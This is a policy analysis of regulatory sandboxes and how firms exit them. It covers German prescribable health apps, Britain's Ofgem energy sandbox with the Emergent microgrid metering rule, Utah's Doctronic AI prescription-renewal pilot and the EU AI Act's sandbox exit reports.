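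An app may still work even if its trial has a high risk of bias. Patients in trials of talking therapy almost always know what they are receiving, so a strict reviewer would mark most of those trials down too. Several of the 16 publications also assess the same trials, and a single reviewer selected the publications from a search that ended in December 2024. But the trials' defects are specific, and BfArM could require makers to fix some of them at modest cost. It could insist on a public protocol before a trial starts and reject results from trials whose dropout rate exceeds a set limit.

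The makers object to the insurers raising these points at all. SVDGV (2025) asked GKV-Spitzenverband to delete the chapter on evidence from an earlier report, arguing that judging evidence is BfArM's job and that the insurers had not examined the studies. BfArM does have that job, which protects makers from being judged by insurers, who would save money by failing them. But the insurers' criticism may still be right, particularly as independent researchers have published much the same objections.

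### Who pays for an unproven app

In the first year after listing, the maker sets the price. From the 13th month a negotiated price applies, but the maker and the insurers can negotiate it only once the trial is over. Until then the insurers keep paying the maker's price, and they later claim back the difference. For the 40 apps that had a negotiated or arbitrated price by the end of 2025, the average price fell from €552 to €227.

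GKV-Spitzenverband calculates that the insurers have paid €119 million above the negotiated level since 2020. They paid €56 million of this during the apps' first year and have no right to recover it. The makers are supposed to repay the other €63 million, which the insurers paid after the first year. If an app fails to prove a benefit, its price from the 13th month is normally zero, so the maker owes everything it has received since then.

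Such a claim is worth little if the company has no money to pay it. By the end of 2025, nine makers had filed for insolvency, and over €25 million in claims for removed apps was at risk. A maker whose app fails loses its main income and receives a large bill at the same time. An Australian bank with a restricted licence had to hold a reserve for its own closure. Germany could similarly have held the disputed part of each payment in a blocked account until BfArM decided.

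The insurers want to go much further. GKV-Spitzenverband calls for an end to provisional listing and for the negotiated price to apply from the first day. *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), a statement from AOK-Bundesverband, the federation of one of the largest groups of insurers, calls for the same changes and for apps to meet the standard of proof that applies to other insured treatments.

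These are separate proposals, and the insurers' figures support the change in price better than the abolition. Insurers cannot reclaim about €7.5 million that they spent on the 16 removed apps in the apps' first year on the list, roughly 2% of the €400 million they have spent on all apps since 2020. Most of the excess spending came from high prices for apps that later passed. These figures leave out the possible harm to patients, who may put off a treatment that works while they spend three months with an app that does nothing.

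Makers and some researchers reply that small companies need the income to pay for a trial. Zapp and colleagues criticize the existing studies, but they also want Germany to address the financial difficulties makers face while producing evidence. According to the analysis of BfArM's decisions, provisional listing also gives patients earlier access while data are being collected.

Makers proved a benefit for 14 apps before BfArM listed them, so a trial is possible before an app earns any reimbursement. In 2025 two of the six new apps took this route, the highest share so far. But the companies that do this may be the ones with the most money or the easiest illness to study, and nobody knows how many of the 34 apps that passed later would have had a trial without the income from provisional listing. Provisional listing may also make some trials harder, because a patient who can get the app on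 prescription has little reason to join a study that might put them on a waiting list.

Makers also complain about the exit criterion itself. BVMed, the medical technology association, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and some of the requirements on makers opaque or very high. The complaint about opacity has some support. In *Evidence requirements of permanently listed digital health applications (DiGA) and their implementation*, Mäder, Timpel and colleagues (2023) set out to identify what BfArM expects of a study and noted that no comprehensive overview existed. A firm facing a fixed deadline needs to know the standard at the start, because it will rarely have time for another trial.

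### Measuring results after the exit

A permanent listing has no expiry date, and use can change substantially afterwards. Oviva Direkt, an app for people with obesity, passed after a 21-month trial. Patients activated it 126,000 times in 2024 and 307,000 times in 2025, when it accounted for 44% of all app use. GKV-Spitzenverband attributes such growth largely to advertising and to "prescription services", where a patient fills in a short online questionnaire and then has a video consultation with a telemedicine doctor, who certifies the diagnosis. The insurers it represents have an interest in lower volumes, and an effective app for a common illness should spread. But people who come through an advertisement may be less ill or less committed than the volunteers in a trial, so the average benefit could be smaller.

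Makers have to notify BfArM of significant changes to their apps, as Upstart had to notify the CFPB. BfArM can remove an app that no longer meets the data protection rules.

Germany is now adding a continuous check. Under a draft regulation from 2025, makers would regularly send BfArM data on how long and how often patients use each app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health. BfArM would publish the results in its directory, and makers would supply them for price negotiations. The law also requires part of the price to depend on results. GKV-Spitzenverband says this requirement starts in January 2026, although the first data are not due until April 2027. The makers say results-based pay takes effect only in 2027.

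Insurers and app makers, who agree on little else, both oppose the plan as bureaucracy from which they will learn nothing. A trade statement carried by DeutschesApothekenPortal (2026) lists the measurement rules among the superfluous requirements that should be abolished. The objection is reasonable for the health ratings. Many people look for help when their symptoms are at their worst and would improve somewhat anyway, so without a comparison group even a useless app will appear to work. The usage data are more valuable. If patients in the trial used an app for 60 days on average and ordinary patients stop after 10, the trial result probably does not apply to them.

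A newer proposed amendment, described in Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026), would cut an app's price from January 2027 by the share of users who stop within the first 28 days. If 30% stopped early, a price of €227 would fall to about €159. SVDGV objects that the maker is not at fault when patients stop because they reached their goal quickly or went into hospital.

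The deduction would discourage makers from signing up people who have no real interest in the app. It would also reward makers for keeping patients on the app until the 29th day, whether or not this helps the patients. A minimum length for a doctor's video call has the same weakness. Separate deductions for each illness, based on how long patients in the trial needed to improve, would answer part of SVDGV's objection. The amendment is part of a bill on emergency care, which the German parliament passed in October, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Bundestag beschließt Notfallreform im dritten Anlauf* (2026). The upper house was due to consider the bill on 20 November and could delay it but not block it.

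## Britain's energy sandbox: from a 165-customer trial to a permanent rule

Britain's first energy sandbox offered firms no equivalent of the permanent list on which a German health app stays if its maker proves a benefit in time. Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, could relax some rules during a trial, but the firm had to follow them again afterwards, however well the trial had gone. A small company called Emergent Energy Systems later got one of the rules changed, though it took four years.

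### Trials with no right to continue

Ofgem opened its sandbox to applicants twice in 2017. Its *Insights from running the regulatory sandbox* (2018) reports 67 expressions of interest and seven trials. Most of the other applicants needed advice about the rules, not an exemption from them. *Outcome of sandbox window 1* (2018) reports that the first round drew 30 expressions of interest and that 22 innovators got help working under the existing rules.

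Six of the seven trials involved using electricity close to where it was generated. Current News' *BP and British Gas named among new regulatory sandbox participants* describes several from the second round. BP planned a nationwide trading platform but would only simulate the trades. The start-up Verv worked with British Gas and a community group on a solar-powered cooperative in Hackney whose members could trade electricity with each other.

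The firms had two years to finish. Ofgem had assumed that applicants wanted to run trials, but found that most wanted to launch lasting businesses. They needed to know that they could carry on afterwards, partly because their investors would ask. Ofgem could not assure them of this, and warned in *What is a regulatory sandbox* (2018) that the scheme was "not a means to change regulation on a permanent basis".

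Ofgem had a decent reason for this. Letting one firm ignore a rule for two years takes less scrutiny than changing it for everybody, and without that difference a sandbox would be no quicker than ordinary rule-making. But Ofgem had to turn away some applicants because they needed a permanent change, so the sandbox was least useful to firms whose whole business depended on one. Ofgem conceded that the conflict "may not be resolvable".

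A time limit also favours products that a firm can abandon cheaply. BP could switch off a simulated market at little cost, but a community battery, like the one in another trial, needs many years to recover its cost.

The Netherlands allowed more time. Under a decree that took effect in 2015, energy cooperatives and owners' associations could apply until 2018 for exemptions of up to ten years from parts of the electricity law. Ten years is long enough to pay off a good deal of equipment, but it doesn't settle what law will apply afterward, when the cables and batteries are still there and residents depend on them.

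It is unclear how many of Ofgem's seven trials led to lasting businesses. Ofgem published its review in October 2018, before the trials had ended.

### Counting electricity in a block of flats

Emergent runs small private electricity networks, or microgrids, in blocks of flats, usually with solar panels and a shared battery. A boundary meter measures the electricity passing between the building and the public grid. Since 2011, residents on these networks have had a legal right to buy electricity from an outside supplier, but the metering rules made that right almost useless.

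The rules are in the Balancing and Settlement Code, which the company Elexon administers. In settlement, the industry works out how much electricity each supplier's customers used and charges suppliers for any mismatch with what they bought. For a private network, the figures had to come from the boundary meter's reading, either directly or after subtracting other readings.

Suppose three flats use 2, 3 and 4 units of electricity in half an hour, and the third has switched to an outside supplier. If we ignore the solar panels, the boundary meter records 9 units. The outside supplier also reports the third flat's 4 units. Unless somebody subtracts those 4 from the boundary reading, the system counts 13 units instead of 9. This double counting was already happening at the sites where Emergent ran its trial.

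The official remedy, "difference metering", subtracts the 4 units from the 9 and charges the building's own supplier for 5. This is hard to arrange because each outside supplier has to make an agreement with the building's supplier and use the same metering agents. Ofgem's *Balancing and Settlement Code (BSC) P455* (2024), the decision letter on the rule change, gives the example of a 100-home network where 20 outside suppliers serve 50 of the homes. All 20 would need to do a lot of paperwork to serve two or three customers each. One major distributor had never come across a household or small business that bought electricity this way.

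Emergent proposed adding up the readings of 2 and 3 from the flats that had not switched and submitting the total of 5 directly. The outside supplier could then treat its customer like any other home. The code did not allow the meters inside the building to replace the boundary meter, so Emergent needed a derogation to try this "on-site aggregation" with real customers.

The two methods give the same answer only if all the electricity passes through meters included in the calculation. If the hallway lights use 1 unit and have no meter, the boundary meter records 10. Subtraction then gives 6, but addition still gives 5 because it misses the unit used by the lights. Elexon's *BSC Sandbox risk assessment for Emergent Energy* (2021) notes that every company in the settlement system would share the cost of such errors, whereas under difference metering the cost falls on one of the suppliers that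 agreed to the arrangement.

### A limit of 2,000 and a trial of 165

Emergent asked to include up to 10,000 customers. Elexon supported this because mistakes were most likely when customers changed supplier, and a bigger trial would include more switches to learn from. The panel that oversees the code disagreed. Its members thought fewer customers would be enough to prove the concept, and worried that an error in such a large trial could exceed the £3,000 threshold for a trading dispute, according to Elexon's *BSC Sandbox Final Report for Emergent Energy* (2021). They recommended a limit of 2,000, which Ofgem adopted.

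A rough calculation supports the panel. If 5% of the electricity went uncounted and each kilowatt-hour was worth 10p, the error in a trial with 10,000 customers would pass £3,000 in about a week, based on Elexon's estimates of household consumption. With 2,000 customers it would take about a month, which leaves much more time to notice the problem.

The trial was far smaller than either number. Emergent Energy's *BSC Sandbox Evaluation Report* (2026) reports about 165 customers, 8% of the limit, with 108 in a Gateshead tower block and 57 in three low-rise blocks in Nottingham. About 80 customers at these sites were already buying from an outside supplier when the trial began, and it is not clear whether the 165 includes them.

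Emergent does not report how many people changed supplier during the trial, although Elexon had identified switching as the riskiest part. The trial is therefore better evidence that the addition works than that the records stay correct as residents come and go. Emergent estimates that the permanent rule could eventually apply to hundreds of thousands of households.

### Four years to a permanent rule

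| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | Emergent applies for a sandbox |
| 26 May 2021 | Ofgem grants the derogation |
| 31 May 2023 | Emergent proposes a permanent rule, known as P455 |
| 9 May 2024 | The code's panel recommends P455 |
| 17 September 2024 | Ofgem approves it |
| 24 September 2024 | The rule takes effect |
| 25 September 2024 | The derogation is due to end |

Ofgem's *Sandbox derogation from the Balancing and Settlement Code* (2022), a letter from March of that year, only corrected a mistaken reference in the 2021 letter and left the trial dates unchanged. Emergent's evaluation, however, gives March 2022 as the date when Ofgem formally granted the derogation.

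The derogation lasted two years. If nobody had proposed a permanent rule by then, the sites would have had to return to the old arrangements. A proposal extended the derogation by up to a year while the industry and Ofgem considered it. These terms were clearly better than those of the first seven trials, because Emergent knew from the start what it had to do next, though not whether it would succeed. None of the seven could have used this route, because Emergent's application was the first under the code's own sandbox.

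Emergent was not a party to the code, so it also needed permission to propose the change. The panel gave it special status as a proposer. Otherwise, it would have had to persuade one of the parties to propose the change, and those parties include electricity suppliers that compete with it for customers.

The new rule took effect one day before the derogation was due to end. If Ofgem had needed another two weeks, it would have had to extend the derogation or return the sites to the old rules. Nobody would have lost power, because the boundary meters were still in place and the building's supplier could return to using them at any time. This exit plan was simple and cheap, but it would have brought back the double counting unless the suppliers signed the contracts they had avoided for years.

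### The evidence Ofgem accepted

Ofgem had to decide whether P455 would serve the code's objectives, mainly competition between suppliers, better than the existing rules. Ofgem concluded in its decision letter that the trial had "demonstrated equivalent settlement results as delivered by difference metering". It gave no error rate and did not say how many customers took part. It also relied on an industry group's work, a consultation, and the apparent failure of the old rules to let any household switch in almost 13 years.

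That last point matters a lot because a new method doesn't have to be very good to improve on one that households could not use, and further delay would have left residents without a choice that the law already gave them. Ofgem also limited the risk. The rule covers only households and small businesses, each scheme goes on a central register, and the code's ordinary checks apply to the method.

But four sites cannot show that the method is accurate everywhere, because it applies the same calculation to buildings with different wiring. An unrecorded connection in one block is hardly evidence about the wiring in another, so a trial with the full 2,000 customers would have left much of this risk in place. Checking each new building before it starts to use the method, and from time to time afterwards, would be more useful.

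The published version of Emergent's evaluation is dated February 2026, 17 months after Ofgem approved the rule, so it played no part in that decision. Ofgem had allowed the firm to assess itself. Emergent judged that the trial had met all its aims, including a lower cost than difference metering, but it published no cost figures. The missing figures matter less than they would for a product that could hurt people, because Emergent's explanation of where the savings come from is plausible and Ofgem agreed with it.

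### Cutting the power to test a sum

Before relying on the new method, Emergent had to carry out a "proving test" to show that the readings from all the customers in a building, including those who had switched, added up to the boundary meter's reading. Elexon expected Emergent to work out the outside suppliers' share from their customers' meters or from extra measuring devices.

In Gateshead this meant measuring about 60 homes on different floors during the same half hour. Emergent could have fitted new equipment for each home, but the new method was meant to avoid that kind of expense, so it temporarily cut off their electricity instead. With those homes disconnected, the boundary meter should have matched the total from Emergent's own meters.

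Emergent called the test "hugely expensive, laborious and highly invasive" and wanted simple tests for simple proposals. It has a point about the cost, but the residents who lost power were customers of other suppliers and had not chosen Emergent's product. The evaluation doesn't mention the power cuts when it discusses effects on residents, only later, among the things that went wrong. Emergent doesn't say how long the cuts lasted or whether anyone in the tower depended on medical equipment.

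Still, the test had more purpose than Emergent suggests when it calls the calculation "extremely simple". The calculation adds up meter readings, but the test was meant to find electricity that passed through no known meter, which is likely in a tower block. Two representatives of meter operators had raised the same risk in the 2021 consultation and asked for more auditing. Elexon had also planned to use any discrepancy to adjust the calculation, and possibly to improve the permanent rule.

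A less disruptive test was probably available. Emergent could have read the 60 meters at the start and end of a month and compared their total consumption with the boundary meter's, after allowing for the building's own generation. If each round of readings took three hours, differences in timing would affect the result by less than 1%, and a steady loss of 5% would be detectable. This test would not have checked each half hour separately, and somebody would have needed access to all the meters twice. But no one would have lost power, and the inspector might have noticed the unmetered hallway lights.

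Elexon had suggested that the check's effect on the trial could determine how often to repeat it. Applying the same thinking to the first check would have helped, once it was clear that the only affordable way to do it was to disconnect people's homes.

### A letter on the day of the meeting

The Energy Networks Association, which represents established network companies, objected only on the day the panel met to consider P455. Its emailed letter covered the growth of unmetered electricity, the effect on network charges, the planned move to half-hourly settlement for all customers and more than a dozen other points.

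The panel was annoyed that the association had bypassed the normal procedure. Four distributors had answered the earlier consultation, and the only one that disagreed had changed its mind after discussions with Elexon and Emergent. Ofgem was satisfied that the industry group had already dealt with most of the points, and approved the rule.

Emergent called the opposition "unwarranted" and wants safeguards against last-minute interventions. Its complaint about the timing is fair, because a large trade body can write a long letter at short notice more easily than a small company can answer one, and each month of delay costs the small company more.

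But some of the objections had substance. Unmetered electricity was the risk the proving test was meant to detect, and the question of network charges is still open. The industry group decided that P455 could go ahead without resolving it, because the separate agreement on those charges had no provisions for such sites, so none needed changing. Since 2023, Emergent has used a second sandbox to test a way of dividing the charges between suppliers. Ofgem's *Emergent sandbox decision letter* (2024), sent less than two months after the first rule became permanent, extended that trial by two years. The evaluation is due in May 2027.

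### Raising money for a business that might become illegal

Emergent said it was "essentially uninvestable" while it waited for the rule to change, because it would have no business if P455 failed. In the same document, it lists investor confidence among the benefits of the derogation. A derogation shows investors that the regulator takes an idea seriously, but it expires, and few people will pay for solar panels that last 20 years on the basis of a three-year permission.

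The derogation let Emergent show its product to potential clients. Emergent prepared projects while it waited for the rule to change and closed the deals soon afterwards, which brought in early revenue. A firm with nothing to demonstrate might not have survived the wait.

Emergent argues that larger trials and longer exemptions would give firms more reason to invest. The argument is less convincing because Emergent says it was "nowhere near" even the lower limit on trial size. A faster decision would probably have helped it more. Almost 16 months passed between its proposal and Ofgem's approval, and the first application had taken another nine months.

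Emergent's request for some reward is harder to dismiss, because it paid for the trial and carried the risk, and any microgrid operator can now use the method. The code's panel had seen the limit on customers as a way to avoid giving Emergent an unfair advantage. Ofgem could help fund trials that produce evidence for a rule open to everyone, which would reward the firm without giving it a head start over its competitors.

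### Harm after exit

There is no documented harm after exit in Emergent's case. The worst recorded effect on residents was the power cuts, which the test caused during the trial. But Emergent's evaluation mainly covers the trial, so the absence of later problems from it is weak evidence that none occurred. It is unclear which products from the seven earlier trials stayed on the market.

The most likely harm from on-site aggregation would also be hard to notice. If the electricity for a building's hallway lights isn't counted, the residents' bills look normal and suppliers across the country each pay slightly more, so no one has a reason to complain. In 2021 Elexon proposed that any permanent rule should have auditors compare the submitted figures with the boundary meter readings. If Elexon published the difference for each building every year, outsiders could see whether the method still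 works well beyond the four sites where Emergent tried it.

### Starting from the rule

In October 2023 Ofgem proposed the Future Regulation Sandbox. Ofgem would start with a rule that it or another body was thinking of changing, then invite firms to join a trial to inform the decision. Emergent had to find the faulty rule itself, run the trial and propose the replacement. Under the new scheme, the regulator would do more of that work and could compare several firms in the same trial.

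Ofgem's *Summary of Responses to proposal to introduce the Future Regulation Sandbox* (2024) records broad support but also doubts. Some respondents thought firms were better than a regulator at choosing what to test. Others feared that the process would take longer than an ordinary rule change, that large companies would find it easier to take part, or that trial results would not hold in the wider market. Innovators wanted Ofgem to publish its objectives and how it would define success before they applied. Publishing these first would also make it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results.

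Ofgem was still calling the scheme "proposed" in June 2026, when it announced a separate sandbox for AI. It planned to open applications for a 12-month pilot in late autumn 2026 and begin testing early in 2027 (*AI technical sandbox consultation outcome*, 2026). Licensed energy companies, other market participants and operators of essential services can lead a project. Technology companies can join only as their partners, so an established company remains accountable for each test.

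The AI pilot will keep the systems it tests away from live operations and real customers, so it is not a regulatory sandbox in the usual sense and should not cause power cuts. Participants can use artificial data to see how a system handles rare emergencies, which would be reckless to stage on a working grid. They will learn less about how engineers behave when using the system every day, including whether the engineers stop checking its advice.

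Ofgem will judge the tests against agreed success criteria, but passing them will not count as approval or guarantee a place in any other scheme. Companies that answered the consultation had asked for a clear path to deployment. Ofgem replied that each project should consider from the start which licences or rules might have to change, and that it will help direct the results to the right place. A company whose AI system passes every test in 2027 may still have to get a rule changed before it can use the system, a step that took Emergent almost 16 months.

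## AI sandboxes: Utah's prescription pilot and the European Union's exit report

Ofgem will keep the AI systems in its pilot away from real customers, but Utah's sandbox lets companies test AI on real patients. The first health product in it was Doctronic's AI system for renewing prescriptions. Doctors check all of its work at first, and less of it if the early stages go well. The European Union requires every member state to run an AI sandbox. Its law has a lot on the report a firm receives at the end, but very little on what results would justify releasing the product.

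### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic runs a free chatbot that answers health questions, and it sells video visits with doctors for $39. In Utah it also renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Normally only a licensed professional may renew a prescription, so Doctronic needed an exemption, which it got from the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and it lasts 12 months.

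The patient first proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If the network has a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the AI asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal, and the pharmacist sees that it came from an AI system. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

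The system may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It may renew 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They range from vitamin D to apixaban, a blood thinner. A mistake with apixaban can cause a serious bleed or a stroke.

### Removing the doctor in three phases

The agreement reduces human review in steps:

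| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

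The agreement spells out how the human checker is gradually removed, which the British tests of automated financial advice never did in public. But it sets no pass mark for any of the measures. Read literally, it would let Doctronic move to phase two after 250 patients even if physicians had disagreed with the AI on a third of them. Agreement with physicians is the only one of the three phase-one measures that is much use for judging safety.

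The state has since tightened the first step. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only if the office approves. This is an improvement, because 250 good decisions about cholesterol pills are weak evidence that decisions about blood thinners will be good. The original drug list has at least nine classes, so if the groups follow those classes, physicians would check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advanced. Even so, 250 renewals without a serious error would be compatible with a true serious-error rate of about one in 80.

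The office also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, which treats headaches. Butalbital is a barbiturate and can cause dependence, so it was an odd choice for a list meant to favour drugs with low potential for abuse.

In phase two, physicians review each prescription only after it has gone to the pharmacy, so how well the review protects the patient depends on how quickly it happens. The state has said the review must come "soon after" the AI issues the prescription, but the agreement gives no deadline. The agreement requires physicians to review every case in this phase, although Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check of 10% of cases.

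Phase three is better at detecting common faults than rare ones. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals in a month and three of them are dangerous. A random 10% sample would miss all three about 73% of the time. Doctronic could make better use of the same physician hours by checking every renewal of the riskiest drugs and very few vitamin renewals.

### What would stop the pilot

Doctronic must send the office a monthly report and tell it about complaints and any patient harm it learns of. Either side may end the agreement at any time for any reason. The agreement becomes void if Doctronic fails to meet an obligation and cannot produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, but no particular event, however serious, stops the pilot automatically.

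Utah wrote firmer rules for its newer "care pathway" pilots, in which an AI system may diagnose and treat a few conditions, such as mild acne. According to the office's published answers on prescribing, two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first. The company can apply to move on only if physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the AI has never missed a case that its rules should have blocked. After a severe adverse event, the company must notify the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

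An automatic return to full review is valuable because nobody has to argue for it while the facts are still unclear. Such a rule could work for Doctronic's prescription renewals, and the office could add it to any extension.

### What the first five months showed

Before the pilot, Doctronic had compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Both of Doctronic's chief executives co-wrote the study. It tested urgent care rather than prescription renewal, and a patient with a new sore throat needs different questions from one who has taken the same blood-pressure pill for six years.

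In Utah's pilot, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare. The reviewing physicians, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician accepted 91, and the second accepted about six of the other nine. If the second physician had also reviewed the 91 and questioned them at the same 9% rate, about eight would have drawn an objection, leaving only about 83 that both physicians accepted.

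So a pass mark would also need a definition of agreement. If Utah held Doctronic to the 95% mark from its newer pilots, the system would fail when judged by the first physician's opinion alone but pass if either physician's approval were enough.

Doctors also disagree with each other, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfect agreement from the AI, and the right benchmark is how often doctors agree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This comparison counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally, so their severity matters too. In an early update, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that Doctronic had rated its disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and that nobody had reported a serious safety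 incident. Those ratings were the company's own, but the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

A harder problem is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI fails to ask about a new kidney problem, the physician sees no sign of it in the record and agrees. The office could test for this by having a doctor re-interview a sample of patients without seeing the AI's notes. Access to medical records would also help. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether to make such access a condition of the pilot, and the slides for the medical board list better record requirements among the changes the state has made.

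The AI also seems to have been cautious. When it passed a case to a physician for clinical reasons, the physician thought it had been too careful 31% of the time. Adam Oskowitz, one of the chief executives, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare patients some needless delays, but the extra approvals would be cases the AI had found doubtful, which the 91% agreement rate doesn't cover. Upstart's changing credit model raised the same difficulty. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates but doesn't require the company to repeat a phase after one.

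### Objections from doctors and security testers

The agreement provided for sharing benchmark results with the state's medical board. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) says it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, and that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

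The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician still approved every renewal. This is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the objection to phases two and three, when the AI would issue prescriptions before any physician had seen them.

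In response to the broader objection, Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects every time may be more careful than ordinary practice, and the board was comparing it with an ideal renewal. The pilot could partly settle this by measuring how often ordinary renewals in Utah go wrong, but the agreement doesn't include that measure.

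KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that the head of the American Medical Association also warned of "serious risks" without physician input. In June the American College of Physicians wrote that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use. The college is right, because a high average agreement rate may not show how well the tool works for the few patients who are pregnant, confused or taking 12 other medicines.

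The average also leaves out people who try to deceive the system. Outside security testers found potential vulnerabilities when users behaved as attackers. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that firm blocks prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. But its review was during phase one, when an attacker also had to get past a physician. The office should repeat the security tests without the physician before it lets any group of medicines into phase two.

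The federal government is unlikely to add another check soon. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

### The pilot in late 2026

Seven months after the partnership began, Doctronic was still in phase one. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and the office said beforehand that continuing the pilot would require a decision. It is unclear whether the office has extended the pilot or moved any group of medicines to phase two. Under the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies' public reports should give the date of each phase change and the results that triggered it, so outsiders should eventually be able to check.

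A year was too short for this plan, as 12 months was for most German health apps. The office may grant up to two more years. The office had little evidence of benefit in its early update because it had scheduled most of those measurements for the later phases. This order makes sense for protecting patients, but the state could end the first term knowing something about the risks and very little about whether more people were taking their medicine.

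Utah has expanded the programme anyway. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, Vaidya (2026) reports that the state approved three more health pilots in October. These pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office, and the state has asked the board to help with about 40 more proposals.

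### Article 57 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, in which a national authority supervises the development and testing of a system before its release. Taking part is voluntary. Providers remain liable for any damage they cause, but the authority may not fine them under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and its guidance in good faith. The authority can suspend a test if nobody can adequately reduce a significant risk.

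At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report that covers the activities, the results and the lessons learned. If the provider asks, the authority also gives it written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The bodies that assess products before sale, and those that police them afterwards, must count both documents in the provider's favour and use them to speed up the conformity assessment within reason.

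Neither document is a certificate of conformity, so a provider could leave the sandbox with a favourable report and still fail its conformity assessment. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes the exit report as supporting evidence for later audits and the authority's role as guidance.

The Act leaves the details to a European Commission implementing regulation, which must cover who can take part, how they apply and leave, and what goes into the exit report. The Commission produced a draft in 2025, and *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) still relies on a draft. The paper gives August 2027 as the deadline for member states to set up their sandboxes, a year after the original date of 2 August 2026.

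At least one exit report already exists. The EU-funded project EUSAIR has coordinated pilots ahead of the deadline, and Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues were technical testers in one. Their software contributed to what they call an official exit report.

### What an exit report would contain

Exit reports may contain very different evidence. The 2025 paper by Buscemi and colleagues distinguishes firms that only want legal guidance, for example on whether their system counts as high-risk, from firms that also want technical testing. A report for the first kind of firm might contain no measurements. The Act directs authorities to take both kinds of report favourably, but a report that only records legal advice should carry almost no weight in judging whether the system is accurate.

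The 2026 paper sets out what the testing software should provide when a firm does have its system tested. The tests may cover accuracy, robustness, bias and cybersecurity. A log that shows any tampering would record the data, code version and settings used for each result. The software would store results from different tools in a common format, so that authorities could compare sandboxes, and would produce separate sections for the provider, the authority and the people the system may affect.

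The record of code versions would show which results came from a model no longer in use, a problem with Upstart's published figures. But the record doesn't establish how much a new version may differ before the old results no longer count.

The software is still partly a plan. The pilot used the parts that combine results and produce reports, but not several others, including access controls and the option to run everything on the provider's own computers, which a hospital might insist on.

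An authority and a provider can agree on a threshold for one system before they test it, as Utah did for its acne pilot. Buscemi and colleagues argue that nobody can prescribe the measures and thresholds for every sandbox in advance, because each system has its own sector and risks. This rules out only a common threshold for the whole European Union.

### Combining the two approaches

If Doctronic's system went through a European sandbox with full technical testing, the exit report might show how well it detected drug interactions, whether it worked equally well in Spanish and English, and which version the testers used. A regulator would learn far more from that than from a 91% agreement rate. But Article 57 sets no standard for deciding whether those results were good enough to let the AI send a prescription without a doctor.

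Utah's count has the opposite weakness, because it sets how much evidence the state requires but not what the evidence must show. Anyone can check whether physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions in a group, and a company can plan for that number, but nobody has explained why it should be 250. The care pathway rules are better because they require a minimum agreement rate and allow no instances of a specific dangerous error.

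An authority could combine the two by writing the thresholds into the test plan and listing each result next to its threshold in the exit report. Publication would also matter. Utah posts its agreements online, but an EU exit report becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree, and a provider with a disappointing report has a reason to refuse.

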